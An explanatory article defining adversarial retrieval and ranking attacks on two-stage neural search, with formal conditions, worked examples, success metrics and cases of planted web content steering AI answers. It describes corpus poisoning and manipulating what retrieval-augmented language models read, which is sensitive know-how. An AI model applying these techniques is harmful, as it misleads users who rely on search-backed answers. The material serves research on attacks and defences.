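# Adversarial retrieval attacks and adversarial ranking attacks on neural search: definitions and threat models

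## How two-stage neural search works, and why people try to manipulate it

A search engine takes a query and returns documents from a collection, the corpus, in order of estimated relevance. In neural search, neural networks do some or all of the estimating. Most of these networks are transformers, the family of language models that includes Google's BERT (2018). The large web search engines adopted them in 2019. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) cites Google's announcement that October that it was using BERT in ranking, and Microsoft's announcement a month later that large transformers had given Bing its biggest quality gain of the past year.

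Neural search systems usually work in two stages. A fast model, the first-stage retriever, scores every document in the corpus for the query and keeps the best K as the candidate set. K is called the candidate cutoff. A slower and more accurate model, the re-ranker, then reorders only these candidates. The system shows the top k documents to a user or passes them to a language model. The final cutoff, k, is at most K. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a typical question-answering pipeline in which K is about 1,000 and k is 10 or 50.

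### The first-stage retriever

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage in the corpus answers it by naming Sala Baker as the actor who played the villain Sauron in the film trilogy, but the passage doesn't contain the words "bad guy". A traditional retriever counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, with BM25 as the standard formula. It would have trouble picking this passage out from the others that mention the trilogy.

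A dense retriever gets around this by comparing vectors, that is, lists of numbers (768 of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). One network, E_Q, turns the query into a vector. A separate network, E_D, turns the document into another. The relevance score is the inner product of the two:

s(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d)

The system scores a question against a passage by multiplying their vectors position by position and adding up the results. Because it uses two encoders, the design is also called a dual encoder. Training uses questions paired with passages that answer them, and adjusts both encoders so that a question's score with its own passage rises relative to its scores with other passages. After enough pairs, the vectors for "villain" and "bad guy" are close together.

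In this formula, E_D(d) does not depend on the query, so the operator can run the document encoder over the whole corpus once and store the vectors. At search time, the system encodes only the query and finds the stored vectors that score highest with it. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight GPUs to compute the vectors and another 8.5 hours to build the index. After that, a single server answered 995 questions a second, returning 100 passages for each. Because search uses stored vectors, an edit to a document has no effect until the operator's system encodes the new version.

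Dense retrieval beats keyword matching on some datasets but not all. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, dense retrieval's top 20 passages contained an answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. Adding the two scores together helped on some test sets and hurt on others. Many systems therefore still use keyword matching, either alongside a dense retriever or instead of one.

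### The re-ranker, and why it comes second

The usual neural re-ranker is a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the document together and outputs one relevance score. Nogueira and Cho built the early BERT version. They joined the query and the passage into one text of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran BERT on it, so the model's representation of each word could depend on every other word in both the query and the passage. A small final layer turned BERT's output into a probability that the passage was relevant, and they sorted the candidates by that probability.

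The order from the larger BERT model scored 36.5 on the development queries, more than double the 16.7 for BM25's own order. These scores are mean reciprocal rank at 10, on a scale of 0 to 100. Before scaling, each query's score is one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none, and the measure is the average over all queries.

However, the joint score does not split into a query part and a document part, so nothing can be stored in advance. The network has to run again for every document it scores for each query. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that BERT, used as a cross-encoder, would take more than 50 hours to find the question most similar to a new one among the over 40 million then on Quora. With stored vectors and a good index, the search takes a few milliseconds. For this reason alone, the faster model has to search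 the whole corpus first, and the slower one can score only the documents that remain.

MS MARCO, the public test collection used in much of this research, most clearly illustrates how little is left after the first stage. Microsoft built it from real users' queries, and people marked the passages that answer them. It has one version made up of whole documents and another of short passages. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports on a shared evaluation that used both versions and gave some participants a ready-made candidate set to re-rank.

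| Setting | Size of corpus | K | Share of corpus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO documents (Craswell and colleagues) | 3,213,835 | 100 | 1 in about 32,000 |
| MS MARCO passages (Craswell and colleagues) | 8,841,823 | 1,000 | 1 in about 8,800 |
| Wikipedia passages (Karpukhin and colleagues) | 21,015,324 | up to 100 | 1 in about 210,000 |

A document outside the candidate set cannot appear in the final results, however highly the re-ranker would have scored it. The 2019 evaluation illustrates this with normalized cumulative gain at 100, which measures how much of the relevant material the top 100 documents contain, regardless of their order. The teams that re-ranked the ready-made list of 100 documents produced orderings that differed considerably in quality, but they all scored 0.5179 because reordering a list does not change what is in it. Among the teams that did their own retrieval,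 one scored 0.64 and another only 0.18.

Commercial engines have more than two stages, and their cutoffs are mostly secret, but some details came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. An exhibit on the US Department of Justice's website describes Google's traditional ranking, before the company added learned models, as similar in style to BM25. According to Search Engine Land, the Google executive Pandu Nayak testified that the engine first cuts the corpus to "tens of thousands" of pages and that only the top 20 to 30 results reach the deep-learning layer. If so, the K for Google's most computationally demanding models is smaller than in any of the academic set-ups above. The basic design is still in use. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a search system for physics papers that passes its candidates through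 a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO.

### When a language model reads the results

That physics system is an instance of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives the top k documents and writes an answer from them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its ruling on remedies in the Google case, explains why companies do this. A language model's training data ends at some date, and when a question falls outside that data, the model may produce a plausible falsehood. So the chatbot turns the user's prompt into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and adds the text of the results to the model's input. One witness described a model reading the first ten hits, or k = 10.

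This raises the value of a place in the top k. A person looking at ten links can skip a page that looks dubious, but a Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. Google supplies its Gemini models with results from FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search but retrieves fewer documents and produces lower-quality results. Pages may therefore face less careful ranking for AI answers than for ordinary search results.

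### From keyword stuffing to adversarial examples

Liu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* that traffic and click-through rates fall steeply below the first few results. A higher position is therefore worth money to the page's owner, and people were manipulating search engines long before neural search. The word "spamdexing" was in print by 1996, and in 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist at the search engine AltaVista, named the research field adversarial information retrieval.

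*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), the classic description of web spam, starts from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines of the time used in some variant. For each word that the query and the page share, TF-IDF multiplies the word's frequency in the page (TF) by its rarity in the collection (IDF), then adds up the products. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, so its IDF is 10, and the page scores 2 for the query "apple". If the page's owner adds the word six more times, a practice called keyword stuffing, the TF becomes 12/36 and the score rises to about 3.3, although the page contains no new information.

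Repeating a word helps a page rank for a few chosen queries. Spammers who wanted to rank for many queries instead dumped whole dictionaries into a page. This worked mainly for rare words, because so few real pages matched them that even a poor page ranked near the top. Other spammers wove their keywords into text copied from elsewhere, partly to evade filters that looked for plain repetition. Link spammers built networks of pages that linked to one another to look popular, but this manipulates a page's links rather than its text.

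Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count as spam any action meant to raise a page's search rank without improving its true value. They accept that some search optimisers do legitimate, useful work by helping authors write well-structured pages. They reject a looser standard, popular among optimisers at the time, under which a page is spam only if it has nothing to do with the query. That standard would allow a florist to repeat "flowers" two hundred times to rank higher, which their definition counts as spam.

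Under Google's current spam policies, whether a technique counts as spam depends on deception and purpose. Hidden text, such as white text on a white background, breaks the rules if its only function is to influence the search engine, but hidden text that only screen readers can reach is allowed because it serves blind visitors. The policies also forbid attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of existing rules. A standard based on purpose is sensible but hard to apply by machine, since the same edit can be honest copy-editing or manipulation, depending on the author's intent.

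Neural search models gave attackers a different weakness to exploit. These models score documents using patterns learned in training and, like other neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so slightly that a person notices little or nothing but the model's output is wrong. An attacker can change each pixel in an image by a tiny amount, but words can't be adjusted that way. Attackers on search models have therefore mostly replaced words with near-synonyms or inserted a short trigger phrase.

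This can work because training doesn't guarantee that two texts with the same meaning get the same score. If the passage about Sala Baker said "playing" instead of "portraying", a reader would hardly care, but the document encoder would produce a slightly different vector, which would raise or lower the passage's score for practically every query. Because the corpus has millions of passages, many of them nearly tied, a small change in score can move a passage many ranks. An attacker looks for the few swaps, out of thousands of possible ones, that move the score in the desired direction for a chosen query.

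An adversarial edit counts as spam by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's standard because it raises a page's rank without increasing the page's value. Google describes keyword stuffing as words that appear out of context or so often that they sound unnatural. Adversarial edits are harder to detect because they are designed to avoid these signs.

In a two-stage system, an adversarial retrieval attack gets a document from outside the candidate set into it, and an adversarial ranking attack changes the rank of a document that is already a candidate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* that researchers had worked almost entirely on fooling re-rankers, although a page that doesn't get through the first stage can't be promoted in the second.

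## The two attacks defined

The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues introduced the adversarial retrieval attack as a formal task. It starts from a query q and a target document d whose retriever rank for q is worse than K. The attacker looks for a perturbation p such that

Recall(q, d ⊕ p) ≤ K, with p ≤ ε

"Recall" here means the document's position when the retriever orders the whole corpus, with 1 as the best. Elsewhere in information retrieval, it means the share of relevant documents that a system finds. The sign ⊕ means applying the perturbation to the text, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed. "p ≤ ε" is shorthand, since a change to a text isn't a single number. In the experiments, the attacker could replace up to 50 words in a document or 20 in a passage, each with a word close in meaning.

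The adversarial ranking attack is slightly older. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PRADA*, take a set of candidates as given and let L be the re-ranker's ordering of them. If d is one of the candidates and d_adv is its edited version, the attacker wants

Rank_L(q, d_adv) < Rank_L(q, d), with Sim(d, d_adv) ≥ ε

Sim is the similarity in meaning between the two versions, as measured by a separate language model, so ε is now a minimum instead of a maximum. Any rise in rank counts, even by one place. *PRADA* also limits the number of changed words. It reports that MS MARCO documents average 1,129 words and passages average 58. Replacing 50 words changes about 4% of an average document, but replacing 20 changes about a third of an average passage, which is a lot for a change that readers are supposed to overlook.

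*PRADA* covers only promotion, but Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) define both promotion and demotion in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*. Their attacker adds or replaces at most 20 tokens in a document that the system has already retrieved, choosing tokens that maximise the re-ranker's score to promote the document or minimise it to demote the document. *RobustMask* (2025), a paper on defences with a mathematical guarantee, also places the ranking attack in the re-ranking phase and limits how many words the attacker can change.

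The definition of the retrieval attack counts positions over the whole corpus, so the edited document has to compete with millions of others. The definition of the ranking attack counts positions only within an existing list of candidates, and its formula doesn't require the edited document to still qualify for that list.

### The scores an attacker has to beat

Ranks come from scores, so one can rewrite both definitions as comparisons between scores. Write s(q, d) for the retriever's score and r(q, d) for the re-ranker's. *DeRAG* (2025), a paper on attacking retrieval-augmented generation, defines a document's rank as one plus the number of documents that score higher, and the cutoff score as the k-th largest similarity to the query. The same idea works at K. Let d_K be the document at retriever rank K. Ties aside, an unretrieved document enters the candidate set exactly when

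s(q, d ⊕ p) > s(q, d_K)

For a dense retriever, whose score is the inner product of two vectors, this is the same as

E_Q(q) · [E_D(d ⊕ p) − E_D(d)] > s(q, d_K) − s(q, d)

The left side is how much the edit raises the document's score by moving its vector. The right side is the gap the document has to close. This gap stays fixed while the attacker tries edits, because a dense retriever encodes each document separately. With BM25 the gap can shift very slightly, because an edit changes the corpus's word counts. In *DeRAG*, the attacker adds text to the query instead of the document, which changes every document's score and so moves the cutoff too.

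A document that is already a candidate faces a different rival at the retriever. It has to stay ahead of d_{K+1}, the best document outside the set, which would otherwise take its place. To appear in the final results, it also has to beat c_k, the candidate now at final rank k:

s(q, d ⊕ p) > s(q, d_{K+1}) and r(q, d ⊕ p) > r(q, c_k)

If the attacker wants the target to rise only one place, the candidate directly above it replaces c_k. *PRADA*'s definition covers only the re-ranker half of this pair.

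The condition for the re-ranker assumes that it scores each document separately, as a cross-encoder does. Some newer re-rankers are language models that read several candidates together and write out an order. Editing one document can then also change the order of the others. There may be no fixed score that the edited document has to exceed, but the definition in terms of ranks still applies.

To see how the conditions interact, suppose there are four documents, with K = 3 and k = 1. The retriever then passes on three documents and the system shows one.

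| Document | Retriever score | Re-ranker score |
|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | 5 |
| B | .80 | 7 |
| C | .70 | 3 |
| D | .60 | 6 |

Before any attack, the candidates are A, B and C. The re-ranker orders them B, A, C, and the user sees B. The re-ranker would have given D a 6, enough for second place, but it never scores D because D is not a candidate.

Suppose D's owner makes an edit that raises D's retriever score to .75 but lowers its re-ranker score to 2. The retrieval attack succeeds because D now beats C's .70, making the candidates A, B and D. The re-ranker then orders them B (7), A (5), D (2), so the user still sees B.

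Suppose instead that C's owner makes an edit that raises C's re-ranker score from 3 to 8 but lowers its retriever score to .55. On the frozen list of A, B and C, C now beats B by 8 to 7, and a researcher who checks only that list records a complete success. But once the operator re-indexes C, D's retriever score of .60 beats C's .55. D replaces C in the candidate set, although nobody edited D. The re-ranker never scores the edited C, and the user sees B.

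To reach the user, C and D both need a re-ranker score above 7. C also needs a retriever score above .60, while D needs one above .70. C's retriever score can therefore drop slightly, but D's has to rise.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, build these conditions into their evaluation. They study sellers who edit product descriptions so that a language model will recommend the product. After each edit, they re-index the description and record whether it is in the retriever's top 10 (K = 10) and, if so, whether the re-ranker places it in the top 5 (k = 5), which the language model reads. Earlier studies put the edited description directly in the language model's input, which assumed that it would pass both checks. When Yin and colleagues edited products that the re-ranker had placed tenth, about one in five fell out of the candidate set.

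### Threshold goals and graded goals

The 2023 definition of the retrieval attack sets a threshold. A document at rank K has succeeded, a document at rank K + 1 has failed, and nothing else counts. The later survey by Liu and colleagues replaces this with a quantity to maximise, and does the same for the ranking attack:

Retrieval attack: max over p of K − Recall_f(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p)

Ranking attack: max over p of K − Rank_f(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p)

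Here f is the model under attack, the retriever in the first formula and the re-ranker in the second. Recall_f is the edited document's position in the retriever's ordering of the entire corpus, and Rank_f is its position in the re-ranker's final list. Better positions have smaller numbers, so subtracting the position makes the total grow as the document rises. Sim again measures how similar the edited text is to the original, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to this similarity.

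K is a constant, so it doesn't affect which edit is best. In the retrieval formula, it puts zero at the cutoff, since K − Recall_f is zero or more exactly when the document is in the candidate set. It doesn't serve this purpose in the ranking formula, because all K candidates already have a rank of K or better before the attack.

Threshold and graded goals can give opposite results for the same edit. Let K = 100 and λ = 50, and let Sim run from 0 to 1. An unedited document at rank 101 scores 100 − 101 + 50 = 49. An edit that brings it to rank 95 with a similarity of 0.7 scores 5 + 35 = 40, so the edit gets the document into the candidate set but lowers its graded score. Conversely, an edit that lifts a document from rank 5,000 to rank 101 gains 4,899 places and greatly raises the graded score, but the document still doesn't reach the re-ranker.

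The threshold is closer to what the pipeline does, but the graded goal is more useful while searching for an edit because it measures partial progress. Even so, rank is awkward to optimise. It changes only when the document overtakes another, so an attacker can't tell from rank alone whether a small edit has helped.

Wu and colleagues therefore have their attack work on scores from a surrogate model. For each rival d′ in the list, they compute a penalty, known as a hinge loss:

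max(0, 1 − score of the edited document + score of d′)

The penalty is zero once the edited document leads that rival by at least 1, and the attacker tries to reduce the sum of the penalties over all rivals. In the four-document example, C starts with a re-ranker score of 3 against 7 for B and 5 for A, so its penalties are 5 and 3, which total 8. An edit that raises C to 6 reduces the total to 2, and one that raises C to 8 reduces it to 0. The attacker is therefore aiming for first place, although the paper's formal definition requires a rise of only one place.

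Ranking attacks can have thresholds too. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) start with a document that is already a candidate and require it to reach rank k or better. Their system, CRAFT, trains a language model to write sentences that raise a document's rank. While building its training data, CRAFT stops revising a sentence once the document reaches the threshold. When it attacks a new document, it instead tries several sentences in several places and keeps the version with the best rank.

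For a retrieval attack, the choice between the two goals depends on what the re-ranker does with the retriever's order. *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2016) explains that the candidates can be either a set or a ranked list, depending on whether later stages use the earlier scores or ranks. If they don't, a document at retriever rank 100 has the same prospects as it would at rank 1, so the attacker only needs the retriever to place it above the threshold. But some systems do use the earlier order. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a search pipeline for research papers that produces the final ranking by combining the cross-encoder's order with the first stage's. In that pipeline, moving from retriever rank 90 to rank 5 can still improve a paper's final position, so a graded goal makes sense even inside the candidate set.

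### Two criteria for telling the attacks apart

The survey by Liu and colleagues first sorts attacks by the model they target (the stage criterion). Retrieval attacks target the first-stage retriever, and ranking attacks target the re-ranker. The survey then defines each task by where the document starts (the position criterion), which is outside the candidate set for a retrieval attack and inside it for a ranking attack. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a conference tutorial by the same group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives nearly the same formula for both attacks, with a note that the target is "out of" the top-K results in one and "in" them in the other.

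The criteria usually agree, because an attacker whose document isn't retrieved has to attack the retriever, and an attacker whose document is already a candidate usually attacks the re-ranker. They disagree in the research-paper pipeline above when someone edits a paper to raise it from retriever rank 90 to rank 5. This is a retrieval attack by the stage criterion, because it targets the retriever, but a ranking attack by the position criterion, because the paper was already a candidate.

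An attacker can also target both models at once. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the text with the highest value of

λ₁ · (retriever score) + λ₂ · (cross-encoder score) − λ₃ · (penalty for unnatural text)

The stage criterion can't put this attack in a single class. The position criterion can, once one knows where the document started.

The type of model doesn't distinguish the two attacks, since Bigdeli and colleagues also run their ranking attack on embedding models, which compare vectors as a dense retriever does. The name of the method doesn't distinguish them either. *PRADA* presents a method for attacking re-rankers, but in 2023 Liu and colleagues adapted it to attack a retriever, using documents from outside the candidate set. Their attack was a retrieval attack by both criteria.

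Another practical problem with the stage criterion is that an outsider may not be able to attack one model in isolation. In the 2023 experiments, the attacker queried a complete pipeline, saw only the re-ranker's output list, and trained a surrogate retriever on it. Although the retriever was the official target, the attacker learned about it only through the re-ranker's output.

The position criterion also depends on information the attacker may not have. If a system keeps 100 candidates and shows 10 results, the owner of a page that isn't among the 10 can't tell whether the retriever ranked it 60th or 6,000th. The operator or a researcher who runs the whole pipeline can look this up.

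The position also depends on the query. The 2024 tutorial by Liu and colleagues describes attacks on a group of queries about one topic, such as "How to treat diabetes?" and "Diabetes drugs". If a page is already a candidate for the first query but not for the second, the same edit is a ranking attack for the first and a retrieval attack for the second.

Position is still the better basis for a definition, because it determines which inequality the attacker has to satisfy. The model the attacker optimised against is worth reporting separately, so that operators know which model has the weakness.

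### Hard cases

The definitions separate the two attacks at rank K, which is also the system's cutoff for re-ranking. When K = 100, the documents at ranks 100 and 101 may have almost identical retriever scores, but an attack on the first is a ranking attack and an attack on the second is a retrieval attack. Suppose an edit moves either document to retriever rank 50 without changing its re-ranker score. If the re-ranker ignores the retriever's order, the edit doesn't change the final rank of the document that started at 100. But it gives the document that started at 101 a chance to appear in the final ranking, because the re-ranker now scores it.

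Off-by-one errors are easy to make at this cutoff. In 2023, Liu and colleagues set K = 100 for documents and drew their easiest targets from ranks 101 to 200, which fits their definition. For passages, they set K = 1,000 but gave the range as 1,000 to 2,000. The passage at rank 1,000 is already a candidate, so it would count as a success without any edit. This affects at most one of the ten easy passages for each query. Bigdeli and colleagues define rank as the number of candidates with a higher score, so the top document has rank 0 and the condition "rank ≤ 10" admits eleven documents.

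*Pre-training Methods in Information Retrieval* (2021) classifies search systems by whether they have zero, one or more re-rankers. With no re-ranker, the retriever's list is the final list, so K and k are equal. Bringing a document into that list is a retrieval attack by either criterion. Moving a document from eighth place to second within the list is a ranking attack by the position criterion, even though the retriever is the only model to attack.

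A system with several re-rankers has several cutoffs. The antitrust testimony suggests that only the top 20 to 30 results reach Google's deep-learning models. If so, a page ranked 35th just before that step is a candidate for the earlier stages but not for the deep-learning one. Applying the definitions to such a system therefore requires specifying which re-ranker's candidate set is meant.

A document newly added to the corpus has no earlier rank to improve, so it is natural to treat it as having started outside the candidate set. Adding it is then a retrieval attack, which succeeds if the document scores higher than d_K. The survey similarly lists corpus poisoning, the insertion of adversarial documents into the collection, among the retrieval attacks.

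The limit on the perturbation is harder to carry over. If there is no original text, Sim(d, d ⊕ p) is undefined, and the attacker needs another restriction, such as requiring the text to read naturally. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the change be imperceptible. They argue that in advertising or poisoning the document only has to be retrieved and serve the attacker's purpose. Their attack adds the text of another document on the query's topic to the target document and then replaces words with synonyms. It still starts from an existing document, so the new rank can be compared with the original one.

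The meaning of "corpus poisoning" varies. Bigdeli and colleagues use it for attacks meant to worsen a system's overall results, and contrast these with attacks that promote a chosen document for a chosen query.

The survey's description of the ranking attack includes demotion, or lowering a document's position, but its formula covers only promotion. To demote a document, the attacker changes the sign of the rank and maximises Rank_f(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p). Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the re-ranker's score, which they can minimise or maximise. In their experiments on lists of 100 documents, they demote documents from the top 50 and promote documents from the bottom 50.

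An attacker could also demote a document by pushing it out of the candidate set altogether. The condition is the retriever's half of the earlier pair in reverse:

s(q, d ⊕ p) < s(q, d_{K+1})

This case doesn't quite fit either definition. The document starts as a candidate, as in a ranking attack, but ends up with no re-ranker position. It is best treated as a retrieval attack in reverse, because the retriever's cutoff decides the outcome. The attacker would need to be able to edit the page they want to harm, which is possible on a site like Wikipedia but not on most competitors' websites.

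The candidate set holds a fixed number of documents, K, so whenever one enters, another has to leave. In the four-document example, the edit to D pushed out C. Nobody changed C's text, so by the definitions C's removal is a side effect of the retrieval attack that got D into the set, not a separate attack on C.

It can still be the attacker's real aim. If C's re-ranker score had been 8 instead of 3, the user would have seen C before the attack. When D enters at .75, C drops out and the user sees B. D still comes last, but the attack has removed the best result. To push out a rival at retriever rank m by adding new documents, an attacker needs K − m + 1 of them with higher retriever scores than the rival's. With K = 100, that means 3 documents for a rival at rank 98 and 100 for a rival at rank 1.

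Many papers use the same letter for the size of the candidate set and the size of the final list. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 pipeline, the retriever passes K documents to the re-ranker, which returns the same K in a new order. A document that enters the "top K" is therefore in both the candidate set and the final list, though it may be ranked last. The survey also uses K for the top results that users pay attention to, which on most systems are far fewer than the candidates.

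| Source | Candidate cutoff | Final cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | K = 100 for documents, 1,000 for passages | the same K |
| Yin and colleagues | n = 10 | k = 5 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | m | k |
| Wei and colleagues | K = 10 | 100 for documents, 1,000 for passages |

The last row can't describe a single pipeline, since a re-ranker that receives 10 documents can't return 100. Wei and colleagues call K = 1,000 unrealistic and use K = 10, but they also count how many targets reach the top 100 or the top 1,000. On MS MARCO documents, their attack brought 55.4% of the easiest targets into the top 10 and 93.7% into the top 100. With K = 10, the retrieval attack succeeded only for the 55.4%.

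## What each attacker wants and how success is counted

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. A shop that wants customers has to be among the results they see, and gains nothing from being the 80th candidate. Researchers use different metrics for different goals, and the same edit can be a complete success on one metric and score zero on another.

### Goals

A place in the candidate set is rarely worth anything by itself, because users don't see the candidates. But it matters to an owner whose page the retriever misses, such as a new shop whose product text doesn't resemble the queries people type, because a page can't be ranked until it is a candidate.

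Owners of pages that are already candidates want those pages to rank higher. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe this as a game in which publishers edit their pages in response to their current ranks, while the search operator sets the rules. Many gains in rank have no practical value, since a page that moves from rank 80 to rank 60 is still invisible if only the top k = 10 results are shown.

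Attackers usually profit by getting a document into the visible top k results. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting language models that rank products and web pages, assumes the attacker is a seller who can rewrite or add to one listing but can't change competing ones. The attack succeeds when that listing enters the top k. Shoppers also read the listing, so the seller has a reason to keep the text fluent.

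When a language model reads the results, the attacker wants the page in the model's context, the text that the model receives along with the question. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain found in 2026 that this can be easy. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims to people who asked.

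Germain didn't need an adversarial edit. Hardly anyone else had probably written about the subject, so his page probably had almost no rivals in the results. When a Business Insider reporter published a similar article with herself as champion, the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects his version had an advantage by then because a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it. An outsider can't tell from the answer alone whether her page never reached the model's context or reached it but had less influence on the answer than the other sources.

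Companies pay for this kind of exposure. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package of "generative engine optimisation", the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems use it. During those months, the company appeared at the top of AI assistants' recommendations for boiler brands.

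*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Yang, 2026) tested the same route on ten AI search platforms, and eight cited a made-up concept within seven days. One article on a site that the platforms often cite had more effect than over 20 matched posts on sites they rarely cite. A $14 purchase from an optimisation service produced 13 public posts, and one platform cited the planted content within an hour.

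Other attackers want to hurt a rival. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), clients of such services use them to suppress negative coverage and to plant damaging information about competitors. Planting a damaging article is an ordinary retrieval or ranking attack in which the promoted document is hostile. To lower a competitor's own page, an attacker usually pushes other pages above it.

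A page's owner sometimes wants it to rank lower. *Someone Hid It* (2026) presents an attack that edits a document so that retrievers are less likely to return it. A company that has to publish an unfavourable report could use such an attack to make the report hard to find.

### One query, one topic or any query

Early research on ranking attacks mostly paired one document with one query. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, argue that this doesn't fit commercial practice. A shoe seller wants clicks from people who type "shoes for running" and also from people who type "hiking shoe". Their attack therefore looks for one edit that raises a document for a whole group of queries, Q. It succeeds at level α, a number between 0 and 1, if

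Rank(q, d_adv) < Rank(q, d) for at least α · |Q| of the queries in Q, with Sim(d, d_adv) ≥ ε

|Q| is the number of queries in the group. With 20 queries and α = 0.75, the document has to rise for at least 15 of them.

Liu and colleagues built 200 test groups, each with one query from MS MARCO and 19 similar ones from a log of real searches. For each group, they chose ten target documents with an average rank between 95 and 100 in lists of 100 documents.

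The attack first trains a surrogate model on ranked lists from the hidden re-ranker. It then builds the edit one word at a time by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. One version puts five trigger words at the start of the document, and another replaces up to 50 words with synonyms.

After each change, for every query in the group, the program uses the surrogate's scores to compare the document with an "anchor", a document ranked slightly higher. If the edited document scores below its anchor on even one query, the program receives a fixed penalty, which discourages it from doing very well on a few queries at the expense of the others. If the document scores higher on all of them, the program receives a reward that grows with the largest lead, plus a bonus for natural text. As the document rises, higher-ranked documents become the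 new anchors.

The table gives the share of target documents that rose for at least half, at least three quarters, or all of the queries in their group.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words, topic-oriented attack | 100.0% | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Trigger words picked at random from the queries | 94.9% | 87.9% | 33.9% |
| Synonyms, topic-oriented attack | 93.6% | 89.2% | 40.1% |
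| Synonyms, *PRADA* adapted to groups | 86.0% | 72.4% | 15.3% |

*PRADA*, which Wu and colleagues designed for single queries, does almost as well as the new synonym attack when an attack has to work on only half of the 20 queries, but much worse when it has to work on all of them. Copying random words from the queries works surprisingly well, though spam filters catch it more easily.

In a second collection, where the groups averaged about six queries, the trigger-word attack raised 70.0% of its targets for every query. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the smaller groups, so an "all queries" rate means little without the group size. The researchers also trained and tested the attack on the same groups, so the results don't show how the document would rank for queries that the attacker hadn't listed in advance, such as a shoe query that the seller hadn't thought of.

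The gains also depend on how the search engine changes afterwards. Liu and colleagues let the attack adapt through four rounds of updates. As new documents were added to the corpus, the trigger-word attack's success rate for all 20 queries fell from 48.6% to 37.7%. As documents were removed, it rose to 66.2%, presumably because the target had fewer competitors. The rate fell furthest, to 19.8%, when the operator retrained the re-ranker to treat documents that had climbed more than 20 places in a round as irrelevant.

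A website owner can also cover a topic by making many pages, each aimed at a slightly different query. Google forbids doorway abuse, in which sites or pages created to rank for specific, similar queries lead users to intermediate pages that are less useful than the final destination.

The broadest attacks target any query. Wang and colleagues call an attack on one query "local" and an attack on an entire collection of queries "global". A global promotion attack would suit an advertiser who wants to appear in the results for every query, like the spammers who once put dictionaries in their pages.

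The attack in *Someone Hid It* also targets no particular query, but it demotes documents. The paper considers reversing it, which could make a document appear for unrelated queries, such as a toy shop for searches about a cartoon. Reversal looks less promising for raising a document on queries it already fits. This is roughly the difference between entering a candidate set and moving up within one, and it arises because the attack changes which topics a document seems to belong to but does little to distinguish it from other documents on the same topic.

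### Counting entry into the candidate set

For retrieval attacks, the most direct metric is the success recall rate, which Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on dense retrieval. It is the percentage of edited documents that the retriever places at or above a chosen rank. When that rank is K, the metric gives the share of targets that met the threshold goal by becoming candidates.

An evaluation can also count success at a stricter rank. On MS MARCO documents, where K = 100, their attack brought 92.3% of the easiest targets into the top 100 but only 43.5% into the top 10. The 43.5% refers to the retriever's top 10 before any re-ranking, so it is not the share of documents that a user would see on the first page. If the re-ranker ignores the retriever's order, the 92.3% matters for the next stage rather than the 43.5%.

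The same paper also measures how far the documents moved, using the normalised ranking shift:

shift = (old rank − new rank) / old rank × 100%, or 0 if the new rank is worse than K

Both ranks come from the retriever. Suppose K = 100:

| Old rank | New rank | Becomes a candidate? | Normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | Yes | 40% |
| 5,000 | 90 | Yes | 98.2% |
| 5,000 | 101 | No | 0% |

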